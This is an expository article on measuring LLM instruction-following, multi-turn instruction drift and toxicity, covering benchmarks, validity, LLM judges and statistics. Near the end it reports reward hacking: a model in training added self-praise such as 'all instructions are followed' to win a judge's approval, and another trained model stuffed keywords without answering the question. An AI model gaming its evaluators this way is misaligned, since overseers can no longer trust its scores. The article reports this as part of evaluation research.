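# Measuring instruction drift and toxic output in large language models as socio-technical risks

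## What it means to measure a model's behaviour as a risk

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Developers build one by adjusting a neural network until it is good at predicting the next word across an enormous body of writing. Companies use these models to answer customers, draft letters and write code. Sometimes a model's reply doesn't follow the instructions or is toxic, which means, roughly, insulting, hateful or threatening. Researchers measure both failures to compare models, and people who buy or regulate the models treat the results as evidence about risk. The value of that evidence depends on what counts as a failure, which inputs the testers try, and who or what scores the replies.

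Large language models are the best-known kind of foundation model. Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues (2021), in *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*, introduced that term for any model that developers train on broad data and can then adapt to a wide range of tasks. One of their examples, GPT-3, has 175 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) and performed passably on many tasks it had not been trained for, given only a description in ordinary words. They chose the word "foundation" because the model is unfinished and other people build the product on top of it.

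### Prompts, sampling and system prompts

The text that goes into a model is the prompt, and the text that comes out is a completion. The model works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a score $z_i$ for every token $i$ in its vocabulary, and the software converts the scores into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

It then draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats. $T$ is the temperature. At $T=1$ the probabilities are unchanged, and lower values shift probability towards the most likely tokens. Many systems also use top-p (or nucleus) sampling, which keeps only the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least $p$. If four candidates have probabilities 0.6, 0.25, 0.1 and 0.05 and $p$ is 0.9, top-p sampling keeps the first three and drops the fourth.

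A model has a distribution of possible answers to a prompt, so a tenth answer can be toxic even when the first nine are harmless. To account for this, Nitsure, Mroueh and colleagues (2024), in *Risk Aware Benchmarking of Large Language Models*, sampled at $p=0.9$ and $T=1$ and drew ten completions for each of about 20,000 prompts, or roughly 200,000 completions per model.

A system prompt is text that the operator places before the conversation to tell the model how to behave throughout. Users normally never see it. It can be as short as "Respond only with a number", which Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) used in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* when they ran 53 models through 56 benchmarks (standard sets of test questions, each with a scoring rule). That prompt was part of the measurement method because some of the scoring rules accepted only an exact match with a label, and a chatty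 reply containing the right number could have gone unscored.

### From a construct to a number

A hypothetical parcel company rents a model for its customer-service bot and writes a system prompt with three rules: keep every reply under 80 words, never promise a refund, and stay courteous. The company wants to know how often the bot breaks these rules and how often it is abusive.

Nobody can observe "following instructions" or "toxicity" directly, so researchers must infer them from something they can observe. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) uses the social science term "constructs" for such abstractions. Operationalisation is the procedure that turns a construct into a number. For a language model, this procedure has five steps, and the company can change the result at each one.

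Measuring a model's behaviour as a risk begins with defining that behaviour. Somebody has to decide whether "I can't promise a refund, but I'm sure you'll get one" breaks a rule against promising refunds, and whether sarcasm is toxic. If a customer asks for the addresses of all forty depots, a 200-word reply breaks the length rule but is the only useful reply, so somebody also has to decide whether the rule applied. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, call this work systematisation and want it done separately, before anyone writes code or instructions for annotators. Their worked example is text that demeans social groups. The evaluator picks the groups, then the observable patterns in language (likening a group to animals, to objects or to a disease), then a way to combine them, which in the example is to add up the occurrences. People who couldn't audit a classifier can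 still challenge a written list of patterns. A colleague may notice that it contains no slurs, or disabled people may object that it leaves out being called "inspirational".

A measured rate also depends on the prompts used. In *A Shared Standard for Valid Measurement of Generative AI Systems' Capabilities*, Chouldechova, Atalla and colleagues (2024) write every measurement task as the amount of a concept in instances from a population. For the parcel company, that might be the share (amount) of toxic (concept) replies (instances) in a month of ordinary customer traffic (population). Suppose the bot is abusive in 1 reply in 10,000 to ordinary customers and in 1 reply in 50 to hired testers who try to provoke it. Both rates are correct for their own populations, though the second is 200 times the first. Chouldechova and colleagues warn that using hostile testing to estimate the rate under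 typical use will vastly overestimate it. Hostile prompts are still the right population for a team building defences, as Wallach and colleagues point out. The choice of prompts also affects tests of the length rule, because one-line questions give the bot few occasions to write long replies.

The testers then decide how many completions to generate for each prompt. If each reply has an independent 1% chance of promising a refund, ten replies to the same prompt contain at least one promise with probability $1-0.99^{10}$, or about 9.6%. The testers could therefore report that the same bot promises refunds in 1% of replies or on nearly 10% of prompts.

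Scoring comes after that. A few lines of code can check the length rule. The refund rule needs a reader, whether a person, a classifier or a second language model, and readers differ. It also matters what the reader gets to see. "Yes, that's exactly what they are" is an innocent sentence until one reads the customer's message, which was a slur about the delivery drivers. Nitsure and colleagues ran their toxicity comparison both ways on five open models of 2023. When the scorer received only the completion, the model Falcon 40B came fourth of five, counting from the least toxic. When the scorer received the prompt and the completion together, Falcon came second. (First and last place did not move.)

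The last step is to combine the scores into a summary figure. Suppose a toxicity classifier gives each of 1,000 replies from a bot a score between 0 and 1. Bot A scores 0.10 on every reply. Bot B scores 0.05 on 990 replies and 0.95 on the other ten. B has the lower average, 0.059 against 0.10, even though it abused ten customers. Counting the replies that score above 0.5 ranks A as less toxic instead. The choice of summary also matters for instruction-following. If a bot breaks each of its three rules in 10 replies out of 100, it passes 90% of the individual checks, but the share of replies with no breach could be anything from 70% to 90%, depending on whether the breaches fall in the same replies.

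### Why the risk is socio-technical

All of that describes the bot's text, but a risk involves more than the text. Safety engineers describe a risk by how likely a harmful event is and how bad its consequences would be, and for a language model both depend on people. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that knows chemistry. The ability that makes it a good tutor can also help somebody do harm, so examining the ability alone can't show whether the model is safe. The risk is called "socio-technical" because it lies in the model's behaviour together with the users, purposes and institutions around it.

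Whether toxic text does harm also depends on the context. "You people are vermin" is dialogue when a novelist asks for a villain's speech, teaching material when a moderation team asks for examples of what to remove, and abuse when a parcel company's chatbot sends it to a customer. Context also determines the harm from failing an instruction. If the limit is 80 words, a 90-word reply does no damage in a web chat, but if the company sends its replies through a text-message service that cuts them off at the limit, the customer may lose the sentence with the collection address.

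People also disagree about whose loss counts. *Mapping the individual, social, and biospheric impacts of Foundation Models* (Domínguez Hernández, Katell and colleagues, 2024) treats risk as relational, using the example of hiring software that makes racially biased recommendations. Policymakers and civil-society groups see a threat to people's rights, while the company using the software may think mainly of its reputation. This makes it difficult to test a foundation model for risk before anyone has built a product on it. Bommasani and colleagues remark that it is easier to reason about the social impact of a particular system with particular users than about that of a model that could be used anywhere.

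Most safety benchmarks do not measure how severe a failure is. Yu and colleagues reviewed 210 of them and found that 166 relied mainly or entirely on the share of outputs that passed or failed. Only 36 distinguished degrees of severity, and 14 of those had a principled basis for the degrees they used. Yu and colleagues coded the benchmarks by hand, so they advise readers to treat the exact counts as indicative, but the imbalance is too large for a few coding errors to explain. They add that halving a model's toxicity score may not halve anyone's exposure to harm, because hardly anyone has checked how the scale relates to harm.

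### Reliability and validity

Jacobs and Wallach offer two ideas from the social sciences for judging whether a number like the parcel company's is any good. A measurement is reliable if similar inputs, perhaps at different times, give similar results. It is valid if the results mean what their users take them to mean. They compare reliability to precision in statistics and validity to freedom from bias.

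Their example of unreliability is a New York schoolteacher with 26 years' experience whom a statistical model rated at 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next. Teachers do not change that much in a year, so the fault probably lay in the measurement. Sometimes, though, scores differ because the thing being measured has changed. This can happen with a rented language model, because the provider may have updated it between two tests.

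Yu and colleagues list the random seed, the phrasing of the prompt and the version of the scorer as further sources of variation in language model results. Desai and colleagues found another when they compared their rankings of models with those from HELM, an older benchmark suite. They used a correlation that is 1 when two rankings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated. The average was 0.74 on ten shared benchmarks, but 0.25 on four others where the model writes a free answer that has to match a label exactly, probably because HELM had shown its models some worked examples first. Both averages are rough because only three models were in both sets, but presenting the same questions differently was apparently enough to change the rankings substantially. Few benchmark authors report how much their results might vary. *EvalSafetyGap (2026)* cites a review by Bean and colleagues of 445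 articles on benchmarks, of which 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

A measurement can be reliable without being valid. A script that searches the bot's replies for forty swearwords returns the same count every time, but it misses insults that contain none of those words. Jacobs and Wallach call validity "always a matter of degree" and split it into seven aspects, and Wallach and colleagues apply the same seven to generative AI. *Neither Valid nor Reliable? (2025)* draws on the scheme to examine language models that score other models' output.

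| Aspect of validity | What it asks | Asked of the parcel bot's toxicity score |
|---|---|---|
| Face | Do the results look plausible? | Do staff who read the worst-scoring replies find them rude? |
| Content | Does the procedure cover the construct, and only the construct? | Do sneers count as well as swearwords? |
| Convergent | Do the results agree with a trusted measure of the same thing? | Do trained annotators put the replies in a similar order? |
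| Discriminant | Do they differ from measures of other things? | Does "your parcel is lost" score low, though it is bad news? |
| Predictive | Do they forecast related facts that the procedure did not use? | Do customers who received high-scoring replies complain more? |
| Hypothesis | Do they bear out what people already know about the construct? | Do hostile messages draw worse replies than friendly ones? |
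| Consequential | What happens when people act on the results? | Does a filter built on the score block customers who quote abuse in order to report it? |

Desai and colleagues tested real benchmarks for convergent and discriminant validity. Two benchmarks that both measure bias should rank the 53 models in a similar order. For benchmarks of bias, of refusing harmful requests and of detecting unsafe content, the correlations between rankings were often near zero or negative. In a regression on pairs of benchmarks, a shared score format predicted agreement more strongly (coefficient 0.275) than a shared concept did (0.138). When formats were distinguished only by whether a language model did the scoring, the format coefficient rose to 0.526 and a shared concept no longer predicted agreement. The findings held for models from before and after October 2024.

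BBQ, a widely reported bias benchmark, correlated more closely with reasoning tests than with other bias tests, at least when scored by accuracy. A typical BBQ question states that Maria and John often go to the gym together, then asks who is strong. The correct answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A prejudiced model picks John, but a model with poor reading comprehension might also pick him, which may explain the correlation with reasoning tests.

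These benchmarks may be well made despite their low agreement. Desai and colleagues state that a concept such as bias may cover several different things, in which case good tests of different parts of it would disagree. But if the parcel company chooses between two models using only one safety benchmark, another benchmark with the same word in its title might have ranked the other model higher.

### Where the pairing of the two risks comes from

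Nitsure and colleagues treat both instruction-following and toxicity as "socio-technical risks". They use the two to demonstrate their main contribution, a statistical method that compares models by the whole distribution of their scores, with attention to the worst ones. They do not argue that the two failures share a cause, and they measured them on different data, with different metrics and largely different models.

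Nitsure and colleagues call the first risk "drifting from instructions", a potentially misleading name for poor agreement with an expected answer. They compared 12 models on 5,000 items from MixInstruct, a collection in which each item holds an instruction, an input, an expected output, and the replies of several language models. They used eight automatic metrics, including BLEU, which counts the short word sequences that two texts share, and BARTScore, which uses a small language model to compute how probable one text is given the other.

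Scoring a reply by its overlap with a reference raises the question of content validity. If the parcel bot's reference reply is "Your parcel will arrive on Tuesday," the reply "It'll be with you Tuesday" follows all three rules but shares hardly any word sequences with it. A reply that repeats the reference word for word and then adds a promise of a refund overlaps heavily but breaks a rule. Agreement with a reference is a reasonable proxy for following the instruction when a task has one good answer, as translating a short sentence nearly does. It becomes a worse proxy as the number of acceptable replies grows, and a customer-service bot has many.

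Other researchers use "instruction drift" to mean a decline over the course of a conversation. For example, the bot keeps its replies under 80 words for the first few turns but has stopped by the twentieth. MixInstruct cannot measure this kind of decline because each of its items is one instruction followed by one reply.

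## Failing to follow an instruction in a single reply

An instruction-following failure is a reply that does not satisfy an instruction that applied to it and that the model should have followed. This failure is simpler than drift and can be shown with one instruction and one reply. If a customer tells the parcel company's bot to forget its rules and promise a refund, the bot shouldn't follow that instruction, so a polite refusal is not a failure. If the same bot answers a question about delivery times in 120 words, the reply is a failure, even if it is helpful, because it breaks the 80-word rule.

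Researchers check whether a reply follows an instruction by comparing it with a reference answer, testing it with code, working through a checklist, or asking a second language model to judge it, and each method is prone to different errors.

### Wrong answers, vague requests and inability

A reply can follow every instruction and still be wrong. "Your parcel arrives on Tuesday" follows instructions to be brief and courteous and to make no promises, even if the parcel is coming on Thursday. *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) introduced a test called IFEval. One of its prompts is a question about who built the first artificial ice rink, to be answered in fewer than 487 words. The scoring code counts the words but doesn't check whether the name is correct.

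Training can also improve answer quality without improving instruction following. *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* (2026) compared ways of selecting a small, high-quality part of a training set. Selection improved results on tests of knowledge and answer quality, but the model trained on the whole set did better on IFEval, which tests instruction following.

Failures to follow vague instructions are harder to classify. Zhou and colleagues give the example of an instruction to reason in detail "but do not overexplain", where nobody can state the standard a reply must meet. A reply fails a vague instruction only when it fits no reasonable reading of it. If a customer asks the bot to "keep it short" and gets 60 words, the reply fits a reasonable reading, so it would be odd to call it a failure even if the customer had 20 words in mind.

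A model's inability to follow an instruction is different from a failure, which is a property of a single reply. Some instructions are impossible to follow. A bot with no access to tracking data can't say where the van is, so a reply that admits this is not a failure. Other instructions are possible but the model is bad at them, such as writing exactly 80 words. A 90-word reply is still a failure, and inability is the likely cause. Sampling many completions helps show whether the model is unable to follow the instruction, because a model that gets the length right in 70 of 100 attempts can evidently do it.

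Whether a model follows every instruction also depends on how it is run. In *AdvancedIF*, He, Li and colleagues (2025) tested several models with extended reasoning before the answer and with as little reasoning as possible. Claude 4 Sonnet satisfied every requirement on 63.8% of prompts with extended reasoning and 58.2% with minimal reasoning, so it could have avoided at least some of the failures in the second run by reasoning more.

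### Similarity to a reference answer

The oldest method needs no analysis of the instruction at all, only a good answer to compare the reply with. BLEU, which comes from machine translation, is the usual formula:

$$\text{BLEU} = \min\left(1, e^{\,1-r/c}\right)\cdot (p_1\,p_2\,p_3\,p_4)^{1/4}$$

Here $p_n$ is the share of the reply's $n$-word sequences that also occur in the reference, $c$ is the length of the reply and $r$ is the length of the reference. The first factor penalises replies shorter than the reference.

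If the reference is "Your parcel will arrive on Tuesday", the reply "Your parcel will arrive on Monday" tells the customer the wrong day but still gets a high BLEU score. It matches the reference on five of six words, four of five word pairs, three of four triples and two of three four-word sequences. The product of these fractions is 1/3, and its fourth root gives a score of 0.76. The reply "It'll be with you Tuesday" is correct but scores 0 because it shares no pair of words with the reference.

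BARTScore is more forgiving of rewording. It averages a small language model's log-probabilities for the tokens of one text, $y$, given the other, $z$:

$$\text{BARTScore} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{t=1}^{m} \log P(y_t \mid y_1,\dots,y_{t-1}, z)$$

where $m$ is the number of tokens in $y$. A paraphrase can score well because the small model finds it probable. But the instruction appears nowhere in either formula.

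Nitsure and colleagues measured "drifting from instructions" on MixInstruct, a dataset introduced in *LLM-Blender* to train a program that picks the best of several models' replies. Jiang, Ren and Lin (2023) assembled 110,000 instructions with reference answers, set aside 5,000 for testing, and collected replies from 11 open models. People wrote only about 7% of the reference answers, and ChatGPT or GPT-4 wrote the rest. A high score therefore mostly means that a reply resembles what an OpenAI model would have written in early 2023.

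Jiang and colleagues also had ChatGPT compare all 55 pairs of replies to each test instruction and ranked the replies by their number of wins. The correlation with that ranking was 0.29 for BLEU and 0.38 for BARTScore, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Both correlations are weak, especially given that ChatGPT saw the reference answer when comparing the replies. Still, choosing the reply with the best BARTScore for each prompt gave an average rank of 3.69, slightly better than the 3.90 of the best single model, so the scores carry some information. Jiang and colleagues used ChatGPT's ranking in place of people's judgement because they could not afford large-scale human evaluation.

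### Rules checked by code

Zhou and colleagues built IFEval without reference answers by using only instructions that a short program can check. It has 25 types of instruction, including "answer with at least N words", "refrain from the use of any commas" and "wrap the entire output in JSON" (a data format). They generated prompts with one to three such instructions, removed illogical combinations, reworded the rest for variety and checked them by hand, ending up with 541 prompts.

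Let $s_{ij}$ be 1 if the reply to prompt $i$ satisfies its $j$-th instruction and 0 if it doesn't. With $N$ prompts and $m_i$ instructions in prompt $i$, the two basic scores are:

$$\text{instruction-level} = \frac{\sum_i\sum_j s_{ij}}{\sum_i m_i} \qquad\qquad \text{prompt-level} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \prod_j s_{ij}$$

A reply passes at prompt level only if it satisfies every instruction in the prompt, while instruction-level scoring counts each instruction separately. In November 2023, GPT-4 scored 76.9% at prompt level and 83.6% at instruction level.

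An exact text match can fail a reply that follows the instruction. If the instruction is to end an email with "P.S. I do like the cake" and the model prints that sentence in bold, the asterisks that produce the bold type break the match, and the code reports a failure where a reader would see none. Zhou and colleagues therefore added a loose score. The program makes eight versions of each reply by removing every combination of the bold and italic marks, the first line and the last line, and it counts the instruction as followed if any version passes.

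The loose score can pass a reply that breaks the instruction. An 85-word reply exceeds the parcel company's limit, but if it opens with a ten-word greeting on its own line, removing that line leaves 75 words, and the reply passes. Zhou and colleagues recommend reading the loose score alongside the strict one. GPT-4's loose score was about two points higher than its strict score.

A bigger weakness is that the code checks only form. A page of random words without commas satisfies the rule about commas. *Jais 2* (2026), a report on a family of Arabic-centred models, addresses this by treating some instructions as implicit. A reply scores zero if it is incoherent, repeats itself excessively or is in the wrong language, whatever other rules it satisfies. This is sensible, but it can only lower a score, so the results are not strictly comparable with those from the original formulas.

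Scores reported as "IFEval" are also calculated in different ways. Some reports give the strict prompt-level score, while *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* averages all four combinations of strict or loose scoring at the prompt or instruction level. On the 2023 figures, GPT-4 scores 76.9% by the first method and 81.3% by the second.

### Checklists

Most instructions, like the rule against promising refunds, need a reader to judge whether a reply followed them. Readers judge this more reliably if someone first breaks the instruction into small questions. For *InFoBench*, Qin, Song and colleagues (2024) had experts write 500 instructions with 2,250 yes/no questions, an average of 4.5 per instruction. One instruction is to write ten one-sentence hotel reviews, five positive and five negative, each with a numbered customer label, followed by a two-sentence summary. Its checklist has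 eight questions, such as whether every review is one sentence long, and the answer to that one is "no" if even a single review has two sentences.

The score, called the decomposed requirements following ratio (DRFR), is the number of "yes" answers divided by the number of questions. The formula is the same as IFEval's instruction-level one, but the answers come from a reader instead of code.

To see whether the questions helped, Qin and colleagues had three experts judge five models' replies to 50 instructions, first with a mark from 1 to 5 and then with the checklist. The team converted both sets of scores into verdicts on which of two models had done better and measured the experts' agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 when people agree no more often than by chance and 1 when they always agree. Agreement was 0.28 with marks and 0.53 with checklists, a clear improvement that still leaves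 plenty of disagreement.

Some of the disagreement comes from checklist questions that are as vague as the original instruction, since splitting an instruction into parts doesn't clarify a vague part. For example, one simple request is for a questionnaire to help hotel guests write reviews, and a checklist question is whether the questionnaire is "helpful". Qin and colleagues cite this as a case where it is hard to agree on the meaning.

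The ratio also gives every question the same weight. For the hotel questionnaire, the three questions are whether the text is a questionnaire, whether it is for hotel guests, and whether it would help them write reviews. A helpful essay addressed to guests could score two out of three without being a questionnaire. *TOWER* (2024) reuses InFoBench's questions but organises them in a tree and weights them.

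A requirement missing from the checklist does not affect the score. InFoBench had a second expert approve each list. *XIFBench* (2025), a multilingual test, had GPT-4o extract the questions and then asked two annotators to check a tenth of the instructions. This takes far less human work, and the annotators found the questions highly reliable, but they did not check the rest.

### Language models as judges

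Scoring 50 instructions for InFoBench took three experts 24 hours of work, which Qin and colleagues priced at \$1,416. GPT-4 did the same scoring in an hour for \$19.40. Its answers matched the experts' majority 89% of the time, compared with 84% for paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks.

Most large tests therefore use an LLM judge, a language model prompted to evaluate another model's output. The judge may choose the better of two replies, as ChatGPT did for MixInstruct, assign a score, or answer a checklist. The 89% figure is for checklists, and it falls when the answers are used to compare replies. For two replies to the same instruction, GPT-4's answers gave the same verdict as the experts (better, worse or equal) in 59% of cases and the opposite verdict in only 3%. In the rest, either GPT-4 or the experts judged the replies equal while the other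 preferred one.

*SysBench* (Qin, Zhang and colleagues, 2025; the first author is a different Qin) tests whether models obey a system prompt, using a hand-written checklist for each user message. Two experts checked GPT-4o's judgements on 100 replies and disagreed with 6 of 224 checklist answers. This agreement of 97.3% is much better than the previous figure.

That number doesn't show how well GPT-4o judges other models, because GPT-4o also wrote all 100 replies. Most of the correct answers were probably "yes", since GPT-4o satisfied 87% of the constraints on the whole test. A judge that always answered "yes" would have reached roughly 87% agreement.

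He and colleagues used the F1 score, which is less flattering to such a judge if "no" is the answer to detect. It combines precision $P$ (the share of the judge's positive answers that are right) and recall $R$ (the share of true positives that the judge finds):

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Against expert labels, o3-mini reached an F1 score of 0.723 and Llama 4 Maverick reached 0.515. Training Llama 4 Maverick on experts' judgements raised its score to 0.728. These scores don't contradict the 97.3% agreement, because F1 and percentage agreement are different measures, but they make it hard to treat LLM judges as nearly perfect.

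Some judges also give higher scores than others. When Qwen2.5-72B replaced GPT-4o as the judge in SysBench, all four models being compared scored higher. GPT-4o gained 3.1 points and Qwen2.5-72B gained 6.6, the largest increase. Qin and colleagues write that the order of the models stayed the same under every judge, but in their figures GPT-4 Turbo scored slightly higher than GPT-4o when Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the judge. The differences between the top models were a fraction of a point, too small to rank them.

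### Many constraints at once

Real system prompts contain many rules, and small failure rates add up. If a reply has to satisfy $n$ independent constraints and the model meets each one with probability $q$, it meets all of them with probability $q^n$. For ten constraints at 95% each:

$$0.95^{10} \approx 0.60$$

About 40% of the replies break at least one of the ten rules. To follow all ten in 95% of replies, the model would have to follow each one about 99.5% of the time.

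The constraints in a real prompt are not independent, and SysBench gives a rough idea of how much this matters. It has 500 system prompts, each with five user messages, and an average of 2.38 constraints per message. Its scores come at three levels. With $m$ conversations of $n$ turns, $c_{ij}$ constraints on turn $j$ of conversation $i$, and $s_{ijk}$ equal to 1 when the reply meets the $k$-th of them, they are:

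$$\text{CSR} = \frac{1}{mn}\sum_{i,j}\frac{1}{c_{ij}}\sum_k s_{ijk} \qquad \text{ISR} = \frac{1}{mn}\sum_{i,j}\prod_k s_{ijk}$$

$$\text{SSR} = \frac{1}{mn}\sum_i\sum_{a=1}^{n}\;\prod_{j\le a}\prod_k s_{ijk}$$

The constraint satisfaction rate (CSR) is the average share of constraints met, and the instruction satisfaction rate (ISR) is the share of replies that meet all their constraints. The session stability rate (SSR) is based only on the unbroken run of perfect replies from the start. A bot that breaks a constraint in the first of five replies and meets every constraint afterwards has an ISR of 80% and an SSR of zero.

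GPT-4o had a CSR of 87.1%. Messages contained an average of 2.38 constraints, so if failures were independent, its ISR would be about $0.871^{2.38}$, or 72%. Its actual ISR was 76.4%. For the much weaker Qwen2-7B, the same calculation gives 17%, but the actual ISR was 26.9%. Part of each gap arises because the number of constraints varies between messages. The rest suggests that failures tend to occur in the same replies.

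The results of another experiment are surprisingly close to what we would expect if models met each rule independently. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues, 2025) tested five open models on prompts with up to five rules that code could check. The models satisfied every rule in 6% to 26% of replies. Of the fully correct replies, 54% were to prompts with one rule and only 2% to prompts with five. If prompts of each length were equally common and the models met each rule independently 44% of the time, 57% of the correct replies would be to one-rule prompts and 2% to five-rule prompts, and about 15% of all replies would be fully correct. This is a crude fit, with the 44% chosen to match the results, but it shows how quickly fully correct replies become rare as hard rules are added.

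The same arithmetic changes how to read AdvancedIF scores. Human experts wrote the benchmark's 1,645 conversations and up to 20 criteria for each. A reply passes only if o3-mini finds that it meets all of them. The table below shows the results for GPT-5, the best model He and colleagues tested. The last column gives the success rate per criterion that would produce each pass rate if meeting one criterion were independent of meeting the others.

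| Kind of prompt | Average criteria | GPT-5 replies meeting all | Implied rate per criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complex request in one message | 7.44 | 86.9% | 98% |
| Instructions carried over from earlier messages | 6.08 | 73.9% | 95% |
| Instructions in the system prompt | 9.81 | 72.8% | 97% |

In the raw scores, system prompts look slightly harder to follow than instructions carried over from earlier in the conversation, but they also come with many more criteria. Per criterion, GPT-5 apparently failed most often on the carried-over instructions.

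The judge's errors multiply in the same way. A judge that wrongly rejects 2% of satisfied criteria would fail 18% of perfect replies to prompts with ten criteria. Even a perfect model could therefore score well below 100% on such a test, and part of the gap between 73% and 100% may come from the judge's errors rather than the model's.

Some tests measure how many instructions it takes for models to fail. One that He and colleagues list is IFScale by Jaroslawicz and colleagues (2025), which has 500 synthetic prompts and checks replies with code.

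### Which tests are near their ceiling

IFEval no longer separates good models from one another. Pyatkin et al. note that models with as few as 2 billion parameters score above 80%, and He et al. call the test saturated. Llama 4 Maverick scored 89.9% on it but only 51.4% on AdvancedIF. When He et al. trained that model further, its AdvancedIF score rose by 6.7 points and its IFEval score by 0.1.

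| Test | Scorer | What the score counts | High scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| InFoBench | GPT-4 | Requirements met | GPT-4 (late 2023): 89.4% |
| IFEval | Code | Instructions or whole prompts satisfied | Llama 4 Maverick: 89.9% |
| SysBench | GPT-4o | Replies meeting all constraints (ISR) | GPT-4 Turbo: 76.6%; GPT-4o: 76.4% |
| AdvancedIF | o3-mini | Replies meeting all criteria | GPT-5: 77.9%; Gemini 3 Pro: 74.7% |
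| IFBench | Code | Unfamiliar rules satisfied | GPT-4.1 and Claude 4 Sonnet: below 50% |

In 2023, InFoBench could measure little further improvement, because the best model missed about one requirement in ten and the judge disagreed with the experts about as often. AdvancedIF could still measure further improvement in November 2025. The models tested all date from 2025 or earlier, so the remaining gaps may have narrowed since.

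AdvancedIF's pass rates don't estimate how often a model fails ordinary users, because experts tried each prompt on a language model and kept only the prompts that model failed.

Pyatkin and colleagues built IFBench in response to the suspicion that models do well on IFEval because their developers trained them on its 25 types of rule. The suspicion is reasonable because Nvidia's report on Nemotron-4 describes generating training data from IFEval's categories. IFBench has 58 new rules attached to 300 real user prompts that had not been public. One rule requires two statements for every question, and another requires every $N$-th word to be in French.

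Pyatkin and colleagues conclude from the low scores that most models overfit, meaning that they have learned the familiar rules but not the general skill. The gap between the tests isn't enough to show this, because the new rules were also chosen to be difficult. More persuasively, they also trained a model on rules such as "at most N sentences" with N between 20 and 40 and tested it with N between 1 and 20. It did consistently worse than a model trained with N between 1 and 20, although the rule was identical apart from the number.

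### Training on rules that code can check

If a program can check a rule, a developer can also train on it. The model writes several replies to a prompt, the program scores them, and the training procedure makes the successful kind more likely. Pyatkin and colleagues did this with the IFEval rules and 29 new ones, none of which appear in IFBench. Their results for one model with 8 billion parameters, Tülu 3, show both a gain and a cost:

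| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| IFEval (rules in the training data) | 81.1 | 92.2 |
| IFBench (rules not in the training data) | 25.5 | 44.6 |
| AlpacaEval 2 (general requests, LLM judge) | 33.5 | 21.3 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 84.3 | 83.2 |

The model improved on IFBench, which means it learned more than the training rules. But its score fell on AlpacaEval 2, where a judge compares its answers to general requests with a reference model's replies, which means its ordinary answers got worse.

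In one extreme example, the prompt asked what price would earn a flower shop the most profit. It also required at least 972 words, the word "interview" at least five times, four other keywords, and six highlighted sections. The trained model repeated the keywords in bold type and never mentioned the flowers. The scoring program rewarded this kind of reply even though it didn't answer the question about price.

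Pyatkin and colleagues also had GPT-4.1 score replies to IFEval and IFBench prompts with the added rules hidden, so that it judged only how well each reply answered the request. The model being trained scored lower after training than before. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because following an odd rule often makes an answer worse. A summary whose words must begin with successive letters of the alphabet will be poor, and a judge that can't see the rule will mark it down. The AlpacaEval 2 result doesn't have this problem.

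Relying on code checks alone also worked poorly in *VerIF* (2025), which trained a model with code checks, an LLM judge, or both. On CFBench, a broader test of constraints, training with both scored 72%, the judge alone 73%, and code checks alone 59%. Code checks alone also scored lowest on IFEval, at 74.7% compared with 84.5% for both.

A model can learn to please a judge without following instructions any better. In early runs by He and colleagues, the model began adding sentences such as "all instructions are followed" to its replies, and the judge rewarded them. He and colleagues then added two criteria to every checklist, one against such self-praise and one against unfinished replies, and report that this stopped the problem.

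As a compromise, Pyatkin and colleagues raised or lowered the reward for replies that passed the code check, based on a second model's rating of their general quality. The AlpacaEval 2 score recovered to 31.6, close to where it started, and the IFEval score stayed fairly high at 86.1. The researchers describe the loss in instruction-following as slight, but the IFBench score was 30, so most of the gain on unfamiliar rules was lost.

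## Losing hold of an instruction over a long conversation

The parcel company's 80-word limit applies to the bot's fiftieth reply as much as to its first. Instruction drift is a decline in adherence to such a rule over time, so testers need at least one early measurement and one late one to detect it. If $a_t$ is the share of conversations in which the reply at turn $t$ follows the rule, the drift by turn $t$ is $a_1 - a_t$. A bot that keeps to the limit in 95% of first replies and 70% of twentieth replies has drifted by 25 percentage points.

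### Changes that look like drift

A bot that breaks the limit in a steady 30% of its replies from the start of a conversation has no drift, though it may still be worse than a bot that drifts.

Random inconsistency can look like drift to someone who reads only one conversation. Suppose a bot has an independent 80% chance of following an instruction at every turn. In 16% of conversations, the first reply will be good and the twentieth bad, and in another 16% the reverse will happen. Only an average over many conversations shows that the rate of compliance is constant. Measures based on unbroken runs of good replies have a similar problem, because this steady bot gets through five replies without a breach only 33% of the time.

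A bot's persona can also change while it keeps following its instructions. For example, it might start chatting about its favourite day of the week but stay brief, courteous and silent about refunds, as instructed. A change of persona also breaks an instruction when the system prompt prescribes the persona. Engineers also use "drift" for changes caused by retraining or a new model version. These happen between conversations and affect even the first replies, so testers can detect them by repeating the first turn.

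Customers' questions also change during a conversation. If people start with short questions and end with complicated complaints, the bot will exceed the length limit more often even though it has not changed.

### Eight rounds between two chatbots

Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, dealt with the changing questions by asking the same question at every point in a conversation. Their procedure has four steps:

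1. Two copies of one chatbot get different system prompts. In one example, the copy under test must always reply in French, and the copy that plays the user must always sound joyful.
2. The "user" opens with a stock question, such as one about celebrity culture, and the copies talk for eight rounds. A round is one message from each.
3. The researchers go back to each round and replace the user's message with a probe question, such as "What do you do in London as a tourist?" The copy under test answers it with all the earlier rounds in view. That answer never enters the conversation, so a probe in round three can't affect round four.
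4. A short program scores the answer from 0 to 1. In the French example, the score is a language detector's confidence that the text is French.

The researchers wrote 100 system prompts of five kinds: multiple-choice answers, a character to play, an answer format, facts to remember, and a language to speak. They then averaged the scores over 200 conversations with randomly paired prompts. The main model, LLaMA2-chat-70B, scored gradually lower over the rounds, and GPT-3.5 also drifted within eight rounds. Both models date from 2023, so the result doesn't describe current products.

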